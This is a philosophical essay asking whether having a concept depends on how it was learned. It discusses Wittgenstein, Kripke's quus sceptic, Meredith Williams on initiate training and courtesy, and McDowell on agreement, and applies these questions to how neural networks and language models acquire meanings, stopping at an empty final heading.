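# Whether concepts are constituted by how they are learned, and how neural networks acquire the meanings of their outputs

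## What the question asks, and why examples alone do not settle a concept

A person has a concept when she can classify, infer and speak correctly about a kind of thing, in new cases as well as old ones. Someone with the concept of a dog can recognize dogs of breeds she has never seen, knows that dogs are animals, and uses the word "dog" correctly. People acquire most of their concepts by learning, and philosophers disagree about what the learning contributes. Some, most of them readers of Ludwig Wittgenstein's later work, hold that training and shared judgement are part of what it is to have a concept. Others hold that learning only causes understanding, and that the same understanding might in principle have arisen another way. The dispute now extends to artificial neural networks, which are computer systems that get their abilities from training.

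### The pupil who goes on differently

*Philosophical Investigations* (Wittgenstein, 1953) describes a child's first lessons in language as training rather than explanation. The child cannot yet ask what a thing is called, so adults point, repeat the word and correct the child's attempts. Wittgenstein's term is *Abrichtung*, which German speakers also use for training animals. In English it can be called "initiate training". Much of the later argument concerns how such training can succeed, and that argument begins with a pupil for whom the training fails.

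In *Philosophical Investigations* §185, Wittgenstein describes a pupil who can write out the natural numbers. A teacher trains him to write other series at orders of the form "+n", and he passes tests on numbers up to 1000. When the teacher asks him to continue the "+2" series past 1000, he writes 1000, 1004, 1008, 1012. The teacher tells him to look at what he has done, but he thought that was the way to do it, and he may even point to the series and say that he went on in the same way. Repeating the old examples doesn't help, because he accepts all of them. Wittgenstein suggests that the pupil may naturally understand the order as other people would understand "add 2 up to 1000, 4 up to 2000, 6 up to 3000 ...". He compares the pupil to someone who naturally responds to a pointing hand by looking from the fingertip towards the wrist.

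It is tempting to think that the teacher simply stopped too early. But a longer run of examples leaves the difficulty where it was, as a little algebra shows. The rule 2n gives 0, 2, 4, 6 for n = 0, 1, 2, 3. So does the rule

2n + c · n(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3),

whatever number c may be, because the added product is zero at each of those four places. At n = 4 the product is 24, so the next term is 8 + 24c. That is 8 if c is 0 and 32 if c is 1, and a suitable c will produce any other number one likes. For a longer run of examples one writes a longer product. Any finite list of examples therefore fits endlessly many rules, which agree about everything on the list and disagree about what comes next.

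Saul Kripke, in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), turned the same difficulty on a speaker's own past. The account in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) runs roughly as follows. Suppose that Anna has never added numbers as large as 57, and someone asks her for 68 + 57. She answers 125. A "bizarre" sceptic objects that in the past Anna used "plus" for a different function, quus:

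x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57; otherwise x quus y = 5.

Every sum Anna has done fits quus as well as it fits plus. The sceptic says that if she wants to go on using the word "plus" as she used to, she should answer 5.

Kripke grants that the suggestion is wild. Still, if it is false, some fact about Anna ought to make it false. The sceptic allows her a perfect memory and access to everything about her mind and behaviour that could bear on the matter. Even then, the sceptic asks whether any of these facts amounts to her having meant plus.

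Arithmetic makes the puzzle vivid because its rules seem so strict, but the puzzle does not depend on numbers. Wittgenstein remarks that pointing to two nuts and saying "that is called 'two'" is a perfectly exact definition, yet the learner may still take "two" as the name of this group of nuts. A child who has seen many green things has also seen many "grue" things, where a thing is grue if it is green before some chosen date and blue afterwards. Psychologists have met the same problem in studying how children learn to count. On one account, children come to understand number words by concluding that the next word in the count stands for sets with one more object. Rips, Asmuth and Bloomfield (2008) recall their example of twins, Jan and Fran, who both learn to count in the ordinary way, and argue that this conclusion cannot help a child tell the usual number system from vastly different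 ones.

### Images, formulas and dispositions

A picture in the teacher's mind would not by itself rule out 1004, because a picture can be applied in more than one way. Wittgenstein imagines that a drawing of a cube comes to mind when someone hears the word "cube". On the usual method of projecting drawings onto things, a triangular prism does not fit the drawing, but it is easy to devise another method on which it does. A second picture could be added to show the intended method, such as two cubes with lines of projection between them, but someone could apply that picture in more than one way too.

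A formula does not settle a concept by itself either. In another of Wittgenstein's cases, one person writes 1, 5, 11, 19, 29 while a second watches, thinks of the formula n² + n − 1, and announces that he can go on. But the same formula might occur to someone with no idea what to do with it, so understanding cannot consist in the formula's coming to mind. People can also use a formula in different ways. Wittgenstein imagines an unfamiliar sign, "x!2", which might mean x² or 2x (the two agree at x = 2). *Philosophical Investigations* §190 offers a criterion for which one a person means: the way people always use the formula and were taught to use it. Appealing to a formula therefore leads back to use and teaching. Wittgenstein writes that "any interpretation still hangs in the air along with what it interprets", and Kripke's sceptic likewise treats an inner instruction for adding as open to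 a deviant reading.

Many philosophers who want a scientific account of meaning turn instead to dispositions, standing tendencies to respond in certain ways. On the simplest version, Jones has the concept of addition because she would answer any question of the form "x + y = ?" with the sum. This improves on the picture and the formula because a disposition doesn't need to be interpreted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists three problems with it. First, Jones's dispositions are finite. She would die before taking in some very large numbers, and the sceptic can redefine quus so that it differs from plus only for those numbers. Second, people have dispositions to make mistakes. Smith, who always forgets to carry, answers 28 to 19 + 19, and if his dispositions fix what he means, then he means some other function and 28 is right. Third, a disposition concerns what someone would say,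 whereas meaning plus seems to involve a norm for what she should say, a standard that makes an answer correct or incorrect rather than just usual or unusual.

In defense of dispositions, Simon Blackburn points out that a glass is disposed to break in endlessly many places, including Alpha Centauri, even though it would decay long before it got there. He suggests that Jones could have an equally far-reaching disposition to add. Paul Boghossian replies that the glass could break on Alpha Centauri while remaining the same sort of glass, but Jones would need something like a brain the size of the universe to handle the largest sums, and what she would do with such a brain is no guide to the dispositions she has now. The debate is unresolved, so the claim here is only that a disposition does not obviously pick out one rule, not that no disposition could.

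Kripke also argues that the simplicity of plus does not show that Anna meant it. Simplicity can help an investigator choose between two accounts of what she meant, but the sceptic doubts that there is any fact for either account to describe.

Philosophers disagree about what the example of the pupil shows, though hardly any conclude that people mean nothing by their words, a conclusion Kripke himself calls "insane and intolerable". Ginsborg (2020), in *Wittgenstein on Going On*, sorts the best-known readings into two groups. Michael Dummett, Crispin Wright and Kripke take the example as a challenge to the ordinary idea of following a rule. John McDowell and Barry Stroud take it as an attack on a false picture of that idea, on which grasping a rule always means interpreting something. The second group can appeal to §201, where Wittgenstein writes that "there is a way of grasping a rule which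 is not an interpretation". Ginsborg thinks both groups overlook the fact that the pupil is still learning. Children learn to continue a row of dots or a string of numerals before they grasp any rule for it, and a child can see that 1002 fits what came before without first having "add two" in mind. She makes the same point about words such as "red", which a child learns to extend from familiar red things to new ones.

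If nothing in a learner's head determines by itself which rule she is following, the obvious places to look next are her past, her teachers and the people she talks to.

### Scars and suntans

The claim that learning matters to having a concept is ambiguous. It could mean that learning is constitutive of having the concept, or merely that it is a cause of having it. Coming from a wound is constitutive of being a scar, because being a scar partly consists in having that origin. A mark painted by a make-up artist is not a scar, even if no one can tell the difference. The brown of a suntan usually comes from the sun, but the sun is merely a cause of the colour, because the same colour could have come out of a bottle.

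Donald Davidson gives a related example in *Knowing One's Own Mind* (1987). Two people's skin may be in exactly the same condition, though one got it from the sun and the other in some other way. Only the first is sunburned, so examining the skin alone would not settle whether it is sunburned, even though sunburn is a condition of the skin. A state can therefore be wholly inside a person and still count as the state it is because of something outside her or in her past.

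The question is whether "understands addition" is like "has a scar", which depends on a thing's history, or like "is brown", which depends only on its present state. Something physically identical to a competent adder, but not produced by learning, would give all the same answers. Two philosophers can agree on every physical fact about its present state and still disagree about whether it has the concept of addition.

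### Three claims that come apart

Writers who say that training is constitutive of concepts may mean any of three things, and an argument for one often does not support the others.

The history claim holds that an individual has a concept only if that individual has the right past. Davidson accepts a version of it. He imagines that lightning destroys his body and, by coincidence, turns a dead tree into his physical replica, Swampman, who walks home and chats with Davidson's friends. Davidson holds that Swampman means nothing by the sounds he makes, at least until he has acquired a history of dealings with the world. Yet in the same essay he denies that a speaker's words must have the meaning that the surrounding community gives them. Someone could hold the history claim without any social element, such as teachers or fellow judges. They could describe a castaway, alone from infancy, who has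 watched the moon for years and scratches a mark whenever it appears. On this view, the castaway has a concept of the moon, but a copy of the castaway made by lightning lacks it.

The teaching-practice claim is that which concept a word expresses depends partly on how a community teaches and corrects its use. Wittgenstein offers some support, saying that the same pointing and naming, with different training, would have brought about a quite different understanding, though "brought about" leaves open whether the link is constitutive or causal. Suppose a town teaches the word "teal" from a single sample card and corrects its children against it. A Swampman who arrived and began calling things "teal" could be using the town's word, with the town's concept, though nobody had taught him. Accepting this means giving up the history claim. If an illness then disrupted everyone's colour vision, so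 that the townspeople's judgements no longer agreed, a defender might insist that "teal" still had correct and incorrect uses, fixed by the card and the established way of teaching with it. This last step is the weakest, since the card seems to set a standard only if people mostly match things against it in the same way.

The agreement claim is that a word can be used correctly or incorrectly only where people by and large agree in their judgements. According to *Philosophical Investigations* §242, communication in language requires agreement in judgements as well as in definitions, much as what people call "measuring" depends partly on a certain constancy in the results. Kripke's solution to his own puzzle also relies on agreement. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* summarises it, we may say that a speaker means green by "green" if her use agrees with ours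 in enough cases. The agreement claim does not require anyone to have learned the word. If a people hatched from eggs already talking, and none of them ever taught or corrected anyone, but nearly all of them called the same things red, a defender of the claim could grant them the concept for as long as their judgements continued to agree.

Wittgenstein distinguishes cause from constitution in §198. He asks what a signpost has to do with where he walks, and considers the answer that training has made people react to signposts in a particular way. An objector complains that this explains only how people came to go by the sign, not what going by it consists in. Wittgenstein replies that a person goes by a signpost only in so far as there is a regular use of signposts, a custom. He thus treats the custom as constitutive and the walker's own training as a cause, so this passage does not support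 the history claim.

### Networks, weights and language models

A neural network is a large calculation with very many adjustable numbers, called weights. It is made of simple parts called units. Each unit receives numbers from other units, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results, and passes on a number that depends on the total. A weight therefore sets how much one unit's output counts for the next. The network's final outputs are scores, one for each possible answer. A network that sorts photographs might have a score for "cat" and a score for "dog", and its answer is whichever is higher.

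Someone who programs a computer to add writes out the steps of addition. Someone who trains a network to add instead chooses the layout of the units and usually starts the weights at random. A training program then feeds in an example, measures how far the scores are from the desired answer, and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this a vast number of times. Machine training is this automatic adjustment of weights, either to reduce a measured error or to raise a reward. Nobody writes the final weights, and the developers of such systems admit that they do not understand what most of them do.

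A language model is a network whose possible answers are words, or pieces of words. Its basic training task is to predict how a text continues. Given a stretch of writing, the network scores every word in its vocabulary, and the word the writer used next counts as the right answer. To produce text, a computer picks a word with a high score, adds it to the end, and repeats the calculation. Developers usually then train the model further on sample conversations and on ratings of its replies.

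*Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), from Anthropic, the company that develops the language model Claude, describes a case close to Kripke's. Researchers traced part of the calculation by which a Claude model adds 36 and 59, and found parallel paths. One path estimates the rough size of the sum and another determines its last digit exactly, and together they produce 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model describes the method taught in school, carrying the 1. The researchers suggest that it learned to explain addition from explanations people had written, but had to find its own way of doing it. The method it describes is therefore not the one it uses, and reciting a rule correctly would be poor evidence that its answers follow that rule. The answer 95 does rule out quus as Kripke defined it, which gives 5 here because 59 is not below 57. It does not rule out variants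 that differ from addition only on sums the model has never encountered.

Like Wittgenstein's pupil, a neural network meets a finite number of examples, changes in response to correction, and then faces cases that nobody showed it. But the pupil is a child, and the adults around him guide his hand, encourage him and hold him back. They also rely on reactions he already has, such as looking where a finger points. The network had no such upbringing, and it is disputed whether adjusting its weights counts as correction.

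Each of the three claims therefore raises its own difficulty about the network. A defender of the history claim must say whether a past spent on text is of the right kind. She must also account for the fact that the network's weights are a list of numbers, which a random-number generator could in principle produce. A computer running that list would give the same answers with no training behind them. The teaching-practice claim is about words, and people teach and correct one another's use of the words that a language model produces. The difficulty is whether a word keeps its concept when it comes from something that never took part in the teaching. As for agreement, a model's verdicts may match human ones very widely, but it is unclear whether the model is a party to the agreement or merely fits it. Following a rule means acting as the rule requires because the rule requires it, which is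 more than behaving in a way that happens to fit.

Kripke had to imagine a speaker with access to every relevant fact about herself. The people who build a neural network come close to having that kind of access to it, since they can read every weight and keep a record of the training examples. But they do not yet understand how the network works. Anthropic reports that its method captures only a fraction of the calculation, even for short, simple prompts. Better methods would close that gap. If the sceptic is right, though, even a complete account of the mechanism would not by itself settle whether a strange answer to an untried sum was a mistake in adding or a correct application of another rule.

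## The view that training is part of what is learned

Meredith Williams, a philosopher at Johns Hopkins University, thinks the scenes of teaching that run through Wittgenstein's later work are indispensable to it. Many readers have taken them as a device of exposition, so that asking how a child might learn the word "pain" is just a vivid way of asking what "pain" means. *The Significance of Learning in Wittgenstein's Later Philosophy* (Williams, 1994) argued that training makes possible the difference between a rule for using a word and a factual statement made with it. Williams has since developed the argument in books and articles, and it is the most sustained case for treating training as constitutive of concepts.

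### What Wittgenstein says about training

In the *Brown Book*, which he dictated in English in the 1930s, Wittgenstein imagines a builder who calls out words such as "brick" and "column", and an assistant who brings a stone of the right shape. These few words are the only language their society has. Adults train children to use it through example, reward and punishment, and Wittgenstein explicitly compares this to training animals. In the simplest exercise, the child only repeats what the adult says.

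According to *Philosophical Investigations* §§5–6, explanation comes after training, because a child with no words cannot yet ask for an explanation. *Bring Me an Apple!* (Valeri, 2025) connects this point with Augustine's account of his own childhood, which opens the *Investigations*. Augustine recalls watching the adults, working out which thing each sound stood for, and then using the sounds to express his wishes. Wittgenstein replies in §32 that this makes the infant sound like a visitor to a foreign country who already has a language, but not the one spoken there.

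The *Brown Book* also illustrates the claim in §6 that the same pointing and naming would lead to a different understanding with different training. In a second version of the builders' game, the assistant learns the numerals from one to ten by heart, and the adults teach "three" by pointing to three slabs, then three bricks, then three columns. When an adult points to three slabs and says "three", the gesture looks just like the one that teaches "slab". Wittgenstein locates the difference in the part the pointing plays in the whole training and in how people then use the word, rather than in a mental act. He asks what someone does differently when he points to the colour of a blue jersey rather than its shape, and finds no mental act that always goes with one and not the other.

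Training is distinct from use, though, and if use alone made the difference, training would be only how people came to that use. The comparison at the end of §6 lends this some support. Someone can set up a brake by connecting a rod to a lever, but only given the rest of the mechanism, without which the lever isn't a brake lever at all. Yet whether it is a brake lever depends on what it is connected to now, regardless of who connected it or when.

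Wittgenstein's texts leave room for argument. In *Guiding or drilling?*, Bax says one could even argue that Wittgenstein takes being taught to be part of the essence of human language. Valeri, more cautiously, quotes a note in which Wittgenstein asks himself whether he is doing child psychology and answers that he is connecting the concept of teaching with the concept of meaning.

Valeri also describes the picture that Wittgenstein opposes, in which training is external to a concept in two ways. In this picture, the concept already exists, independently of any particular training, and a child could in principle acquire it without any training. A philosopher could reject the first idea and keep the second, and Williams's argument is much stronger against the first.

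### From interpretations to techniques

The argument begins with a regress. In *Philosophical Investigations* §86, the builder gives his orders in writing, and the assistant has a table with written signs in one column and pictures of stones in the other. He uses the table as a rule by finding the sign, reading straight across and fetching the stone in the picture. But someone could also read the table diagonally, matching each sign with the picture one row down. Horizontal arrows could show how to read the table, but a reader could follow them from point to tail. A further diagram could explain the arrows, but it would need explaining too. If following a rule always required first interpreting it with a further sign, the assistant would never get to the point of fetching a stone.

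Wittgenstein argues in §201 that if following a rule always required an interpretation, any action would fit the rule on some interpretation and break it on another, so there would be no such thing as fitting or breaking a rule. But the assistant does fetch the right stone, usually without hesitating. Simpson (2013), in *Wittgenstein & Stage-Setting*, points out that if people worked from interpretations, they would have to hesitate every time, since another interpretation is always possible. He takes the regress to refute the theory that understanding is interpretation, whereas Kripke takes it to cast doubt on understanding itself.

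McDowell and Stroud likewise conclude that a person can grasp a rule without interpreting it, but Williams also explains how. In *The Human Form of Life*, Williams argues that a rule is empty without a technique for using it, and that we should look for the technique in the setting where the person learned the rule. The assistant's technique is running his finger straight across, and Wittgenstein mentions in §86 that this movement may be part of his training.

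Williams (2024), in *The Bridge from Language to Mind*, illustrates the point with the grocer from the first section of the *Investigations*, who has an order for five red apples. He goes to the bin marked "apples", compares the fruit with a colour chart, and counts to five. He needs a different procedure for each word. If he knew that "five" stands for a number but not how to count things out, he could not fill the order.

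A technique also determines what counts as the same. Any two things are alike in some respect, so telling a learner to use "rabbit" for whatever is the same as this animal tells her nothing. A duck is also alive, about that size and good to eat. Williams asks which of the many resemblances between things makes it correct to use the same word for them, and calls this the problem of normative similarity. For the grocer's "red", the relevant resemblance is matching the chart. She illustrates the problem with W. V. Quine's story of an explorer who hears a stranger say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit goes by. Suppose the stranger lives alone and one day says "gavagai" of a duck. He may have made a mistake, or the word may have covered ducks all along, and something has to determine which. The explorer can act as the judge of what is similar to what, but Williams says he can do so only because he grew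 up among people who speak a language.

The last step is that children acquire these techniques only in initiate training. The University of Warwick's lecture notes *Peters and Initiation/ Williams and the ‘courtesy’ of elders* (2016) explain that definition, in which an adult points to a man and says "This is Ned", works only for a learner who knows what sort of thing the adult is naming. A learner who thought "Ned" was the colour of the man's hair would expect "Ned is darker than Andy's hair" to make sense, and would find "Ned is taller than Sally" peculiar. Someone learning a second language already knows that people have names, and what one can say about a person. An infant doesn't, so she has to start with a method that requires less knowledge than definition does.

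Williams accepts that if training comes before any grasp of correct and incorrect use, it has to work on abilities that do not include that grasp. The infant can look, copy and respond to encouragement, but it is hard to see how practising these could give her the ability to use a word correctly. The Warwick notes call this the bootstrapping problem.

People can learn to do one thing by practising another. A companion set of notes, the University of Warwick's *some extra thoughts re 'training'*, gives the example of people who learn to ride a bicycle by repeatedly aiming at a point straight ahead rather than by practising balancing. But a rider who gets it wrong falls off, whatever anyone thinks of her riding. No such accident follows when an infant calls an orange "ball", so the standard for using words correctly has to come from somewhere else.

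For Williams, an infant's early utterances count as judgements and requests through "a courtesy extended to the learner" by people who have already mastered the practice. When a mother hears "ba" and says "Yes, that's your ball", she treats the sound as a correct judgement, and Williams holds that this treatment makes it a judgement. The sentence about courtesy appears in her 1994 article and again in her book *Blind Obedience* (2010).

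### A ball and a metal bar

Williams describes the first lessons as triangulation, a term she takes from Davidson. An adult and a child are at the two lower corners of a triangle, with a ball at the top. The adult points to the ball and says "ball". The child looks at the ball, then at the adult, and says "ball". They both have to look at the ball and at each other.

The adult needs a lot of background knowledge to pick out the ball correctly for the child. She knows, for instance, that balls come in many colours, that people throw them, and that a ball under the sofa is still a ball. The child knows hardly any of this, but her word still names the ball because the adult's competence supports it.

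Williams then makes the less familiar claim that a child at this stage can't tell a label from the thing it labels. The adult may suppose that she is learning a label for the ball, but she learns that the thing is a ball, rather than that people call it "ball". If that is right, Augustine's infant is impossible, because the child has no ready-made concept of a ball to attach the name to.

Williams supports this claim about what goes on in infants with philosophical argument rather than experiments, and there is some reason to doubt it. She grants that a child may make up a name such as "wawa" for a pacifier, and a small child in a bilingual home calls the same ball by two different words. Infants, like animals, also respond differently to different kinds of thing before they can talk. Williams could reply that responding differently to balls is not judging that something is a ball, since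 such a response cannot be incorrect. That reply seems fair, but it depends on the account of correctness, not the claim about labels.

Williams's model for correctness is the standard metre, a metal bar once kept in Paris. In §50 Wittgenstein says that we can say neither that this bar is a metre long nor that it isn't, because it is what people measure with. Williams says such a standard must be made of something that won't bend or shrink, and must take marks for smaller lengths. People must also treat it as the standard, which involves a technique of laying it against things and reading off a result. The technique has to suit human hands and eyes, and people have to learn it before they can measure anything. She thinks words are similar because they are also means of judging things. Someone who has only attached a word to an object, with no technique for using it, can't judge anything with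 it.

The comparison with the metre bar is good, but it gives little support to any claim about a learner's past. If a thief had swapped the bar for an exact copy, everyone would have gone on measuring as before. Williams notes that the standard has changed several times and says this makes no difference to her point. The bar was the metre because of how people used it in measuring, not because of how it was made. Someone who already knew how to measure could use the bar as well as anyone, however she had learned.

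### The step from cause to constitution

Most of the argument is about what understanding is, not where it comes from. If an assistant woke up one morning able to run his finger straight across the table, without any lessons, he would have the technique. Training enters the argument only through the claim that children can't acquire the technique any other way. That claim could be true even if training were only a cause of having the technique and not part of it. Perhaps nobody can ride a bicycle without practice, for example, but having practised is not part of riding one.

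The claim about courtesy turns a causal point into a constitutive one. If a child's "ball" is a judgement because competent speakers take it as one, then their taking it that way partly constitutes its being a judgement, much as a piece of wood is a bishop partly because two people are playing chess with it. But this makes the judgement depend on how people treat the child now. Suppose lightning replaced a toddler with a physical duplicate halfway through a lesson, and her parents noticed nothing. They would go on saying "Yes, that's your ball", and on Williams's account the duplicate's "ball" would have the same standing as the toddler's.

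So the claim about courtesy does not support the history claim, that an individual has a concept only if she has the right past. Williams sometimes writes as though it did. In the 2024 article she says that someone who never had a community never had a full human mind. But the first people to speak had no masters of language to extend them courtesy, unless language and its masters developed together gradually. That gradual development seems the most natural reply for Williams to give. It means that what mattered for the first speakers was the practice they were coming to share, since none of them had been through initiate training.

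Courtesy is not sufficient for having a concept either. An owner may treat a parrot's "ball" as a request for twenty years, and the parrot will still not be asking for anything. The Warwick notes ask what makes a pupil apt to respond to the courtesy. If some learners respond and others do not, the difference must lie in the learners, so having the ability cannot consist only in what other people say about them.

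Williams can answer that she was describing beginners, who receive the courtesy before they have mastered a word and later learn to go on without it. That distinguishes the child from the parrot. But an adult who has mastered "ball" no longer needs anyone's courtesy, so the courtesy cannot be part of what it is for her to have the concept.

A similar difficulty affects what Williams says about computers. In the 2024 article she argues that people project their ordinary ways of talking about minds onto brains and computers, and that this creates an illusion of thoughts and sensations inside them. But she also holds that treating an infant's sounds as judgements makes them judgements. She needs to explain why such treatment gives the infant's sounds that status and only creates an illusion with computers. The most likely reason is that the infant will grow into someone who can judge unaided,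 but then the infant's own abilities explain much of why its sounds count as judgements.

Her case is more convincing if it rests on the examples that teachers use. When an adult holds up a colour card and says "red", the card helps cause the child to say "red" in future, and it also serves as the standard when someone later doubts whether a thing is red. Most causes of an ability are not also standards for its use. If a pill could give people French, nobody would settle a dispute about French grammar by examining the pill. The card's two roles also explain the claim that training creates the distinction between rules and facts. During the lesson, the card is helping to set what "red" means, so the child cannot yet check "This is red" as a report. She can look at a coat and ask whether it is red only once she has the technique. Because other people use the same cards in the same way, the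 standard doesn't depend on what any one person says, which the 1994 article requires of any standard.

This version is the teaching-practice claim that the way people teach a word helps determine which concept it expresses. It counts against the idea that the concept of red existed all along, independent of any particular training. It is compatible with the idea that an individual could acquire the concept without lessons, like the untaught newcomer who uses the town's word "teal".

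Williams's account of pain fits this reading. A child cuts his hand, cries and looks at the blood, and an adult says "Booboo". In time the child says the word instead of crying. Williams holds that "crying expresses pain" belongs to the rules for the word "pain" and is not an ordinary factual discovery. Yet in a footnote she grants that how a child learns the word is contingent. One child may learn "pain" from a cut and another from a hot stove, and both end up with the same concept.

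### Allies who find training too thin

Some philosophers who agree with Williams that upbringing turns infants into thinkers think that "training" is a poor description of it. Michael Luntley goes further and rejects the social reading altogether in *Wittgenstein and the path of learning*. McDowell writes in *Mind and World* (1994) that human beings are born mere animals and become thinkers mainly through initiation into language. He means this as a reminder of something obvious, that adults can think and act for reasons because of how they grew up. He doesn't offer it as a theory of how the change comes about, and he resists the demand for a philosophical theory to back it up. He is not strict about the word, and in one reply to critics he speaks of "education, habituation, or training".

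Bakhurst (2015), in *Training, Transformation and Education*, is sympathetic to McDowell but agrees with the philosopher Sebastian Rödl that the idea of training, as Williams develops it, does not adequately describe infancy or how parents and infants interact. Rödl concludes that the whole picture of animals being transformed into thinkers is mistaken, but Bakhurst thinks it only needs revising and turns to psychology for a better account of what the child contributes.

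One of his sources is the Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who described an infant reaching for something too far away. The infant's fingers keep grasping at the air until his mother sees the movement as pointing and brings him the thing. At first the movement is pointing only for her. Later the child makes it to show her what he wants.

Bakhurst's other main source is the developmental psychologist Michael Tomasello, who distinguishes two abilities. Children begin to engage in joint intentionality around their first birthday, collaborating and communicating with a particular person on the basis of what the two of them share. Collective intentionality, which involves a group's norms and conventions, emerges at about the age of three. According to Bakhurst, joint intentionality is marked by negotiation rather than training. By the time a child starts learning the group's norms, she has long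 been cooperating with other people, so it is implausible to describe her as an inept creature whom adults drill into shape. Training is one of many ways to bring her into the group's practices.

Williams's description of the learner is open to this criticism. In 1994 she said that initiate training resembles conditioning, the building up of responses by reward and repetition, in some ways, but differs because it aims to make the child conform to a practice with norms. Bakhurst replies that she recognizes the problem without solving it. That seems right, because the aim belongs to the teacher. A dog trainer may also aim to make a dog follow the rules of a competition, but the dog doesn't understand that there are rules.

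Still, Williams can accept most of the psychology. A child who looks at the ball and then back at the adult is already sharing attention with her, so triangulation requires something like the ability that Tomasello finds in one-year-olds. Williams's *Wittgenstein, Mind and Meaning* ends with a chapter on Vygotsky's social theory of mind. His mother and infant are a good example of courtesy, since the infant's reaching becomes pointing because the mother treats it as pointing.

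Joint attention also leaves the problem of normative similarity unsolved. A mother and child can look at the same red ball, each aware that the other is looking, and the child could still take "ball" to cover red things, round things or this toy alone. However well they cooperate, the child needs to find out which other things can correctly be called "ball".

To accept the psychology, Williams would have to give up the idea that the learner brings nothing but trainable responses. The more an infant understands about what she and her mother are doing together, the less the mother has to supply by courtesy. The mother would still supply the standard for what counts as a ball, though she did not invent it and could not change it by deciding to call oranges balls. She shares it with other people, who mostly sort balls from other things as she does. Williams compares the role of their agreement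 in language to the role of the metal bar's rigidity in measuring.

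## The view that agreement in judgement makes correct use possible

The comparison between agreement and measurement comes from three remarks near the end of Wittgenstein's discussion of rules. In *Philosophical Investigations* §240, he observes that mathematicians do not quarrel over whether someone has followed a rule. In §241, an objector asks whether he is saying that human agreement decides what is true. Wittgenstein answers that people say true and false things in a language, and that they agree in the language. He calls this agreement in "form of life" and distinguishes it from agreement in opinions. In §242, he adds that agreement in judgements is required as well as agreement in definitions.

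Wittgenstein never defines "form of life". Here the term seems to cover things people do in common without having decided to, such as counting, pointing, obeying orders and comparing lengths. Two carpenters who disagree about whether a shelf will fit differ in opinion, but they agree in form of life if they both run the tape from one end of the shelf to the other, read it at the same mark, and accept that the reading bears on their dispute. If they didn't, it would be hard to say they were disagreeing about the shelf's length.

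Definitions alone would not give people a shared meaning, because people can apply the same definition in different ways. Two people could both accept that a metre is the length of a certain bar, yet one could measure a table as two metres long and the other measure the same table as five. If this happened regularly and neither could find the other's mistake, it would be odd to insist that they meant the same by "metre".

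### Rulers and votes

If four people measure a table and get 152, 152, 153 and 152 centimetres, they have measured it, and the one who got 153 can look for an explanation. But suppose they get 40, 310, 95 and 700, new attempts vary just as widely, and nobody can trace the differences to a bent ruler or a careless mistake. Then none of the numbers is a measurement of the table, even though all four did what people do when they measure.

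Wittgenstein gives a similar example in §142. He says that weighing a lump of cheese to fix its price would lose its point if such lumps often grew or shrank for no obvious reason. Hertzberg (2007), in *Very General Facts of Nature*, finds this conclusion strangely cautious. On Hertzberg's view, if the procedure had no point, there would be no correct or incorrect way of doing it, and so no such thing as weighing cheese. The difference matters because the agreement claim is about what makes correct use possible, not just what makes it useful. Hertzberg's stronger conclusion looks right in the case of the table, because no reading is correct if every reading conflicts with the others and nothing favours any of them.

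On this view, people can all agree on a length and still be wrong. A team of surveyors may measure a wall with a steel tape that has been lying in the sun, and all of them may read exactly 30 metres. If the tape is 25 degrees hotter than when it was marked, it is about nine millimetres too long, so the wall is about 30.009 metres long. The surveyors can discover their mistake by measuring again in the evening, once the tape has cooled, but only because measurements with cool tapes agree with one another.

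McGinn, in *Recognizing the Ground that Lies before us as Ground*, makes the same point about calculation. People justify the mathematical proposition "25 × 25 = 625" by the rules of multiplication, but they test "Most people who multiply 25 by itself get 625", which is a claim about human beings, by asking people. There would be no calculating unless people generally got the same results, but someone who says that 25 × 25 is 625 isn't talking about what most people get.

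### Kripke's community and McDowell's objection

Agreement thus seems to matter a great deal to whether there are correct answers at all, though it doesn't decide what any particular answer is. Kripke tries to explain its role with what he calls a sceptical solution, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes he offers as Wittgenstein's argument "as it struck Kripke". He concedes to the sceptic that no fact about Anna makes it true that she means plus and not quus. But people still accept one another as meaning plus under certain conditions, and these conditions involve a community. Others may say that Jones means addition if his answers agree with theirs in enough cases, especially simple ones, and if his wrong answers are not often bizarre. A child who answers 115 to 68 + 57 has forgotten to carry, and adults will go on treating her as adding. If she answers 5, they will doubt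 that she is adding at all.

This practice is useful to people because they depend on each other's arithmetic. Someone who wants five apples needs a grocer who counts as she does. But if people consider a speaker in isolation, they aren't comparing her answers with anyone else's, so they can say only that she does what seems right to her.

Most commentators take Kripke to hold that "Jones means plus" does not state a fact. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, George Wilson instead reads Kripke as accepting that there are facts about meaning and rejecting only a certain picture of them, in which a speaker first singles out a property in her mind and then attaches a word to it.

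Wright (1984) doubts that the sceptical solution is acceptable, or even coherent. One reason is that "Jones means plus" must have its own conditions of correct use, whatever its function. Those conditions mention agreement, and people have used the word "agree" only finitely many times. The sceptic can therefore ask what makes it mean agreement rather than agreement until next Tuesday and something else afterwards. Kripke could reply that people do go on using "agree" in the same way, but even if that is true, it doesn't settle which use would be correct, which is what the sceptic asked.

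McDowell makes a related complaint in *Wittgenstein on Following a Rule* (1984), where his main target is Wright's earlier work. If each person just tends to respond in a certain way, and a "correct" response is one that matches most people's, then someone who responds differently is out of step, but this does not explain why they are mistaken. McDowell thinks that, on the ordinary idea of meaning, how a concept applies to a new case does not depend on what people who grasp the concept go on to say about that case. He argues that a theory that rules out this independence also rules out meaning.

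McDowell therefore includes meaning in his description of the practice from the start. He treats the custom of using signposts as a custom of following them correctly. Once trained in the custom, people can see from a signpost which way to go, without interpreting it. He thinks it is a mistake to look for a deeper level where there are only dispositions, because nobody could reconstruct rule-following from dispositions alone.

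McGinn also rejects the idea that the community's responses determine what is correct, but she doubts that McDowell has avoided the opposite error. He describes understanding a series as a definite state in light of which it is completely settled which numbers to write. She finds it hard to see how this differs from the picture Wittgenstein criticizes, in which the whole future use of a word is somehow already present in the mind. On her reading, Wittgenstein only describes what people do. They have a practice of continuing series, in which they call writing 1002 after 1000 "following the order". She thinks looking for a further link between the rule and the number only brings the puzzle back.

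McDowell is surely right that being wrong is different from being unusual, but he takes the difference for granted, so he can't explain how any creature could come to recognize it.

### How rule-following could arise

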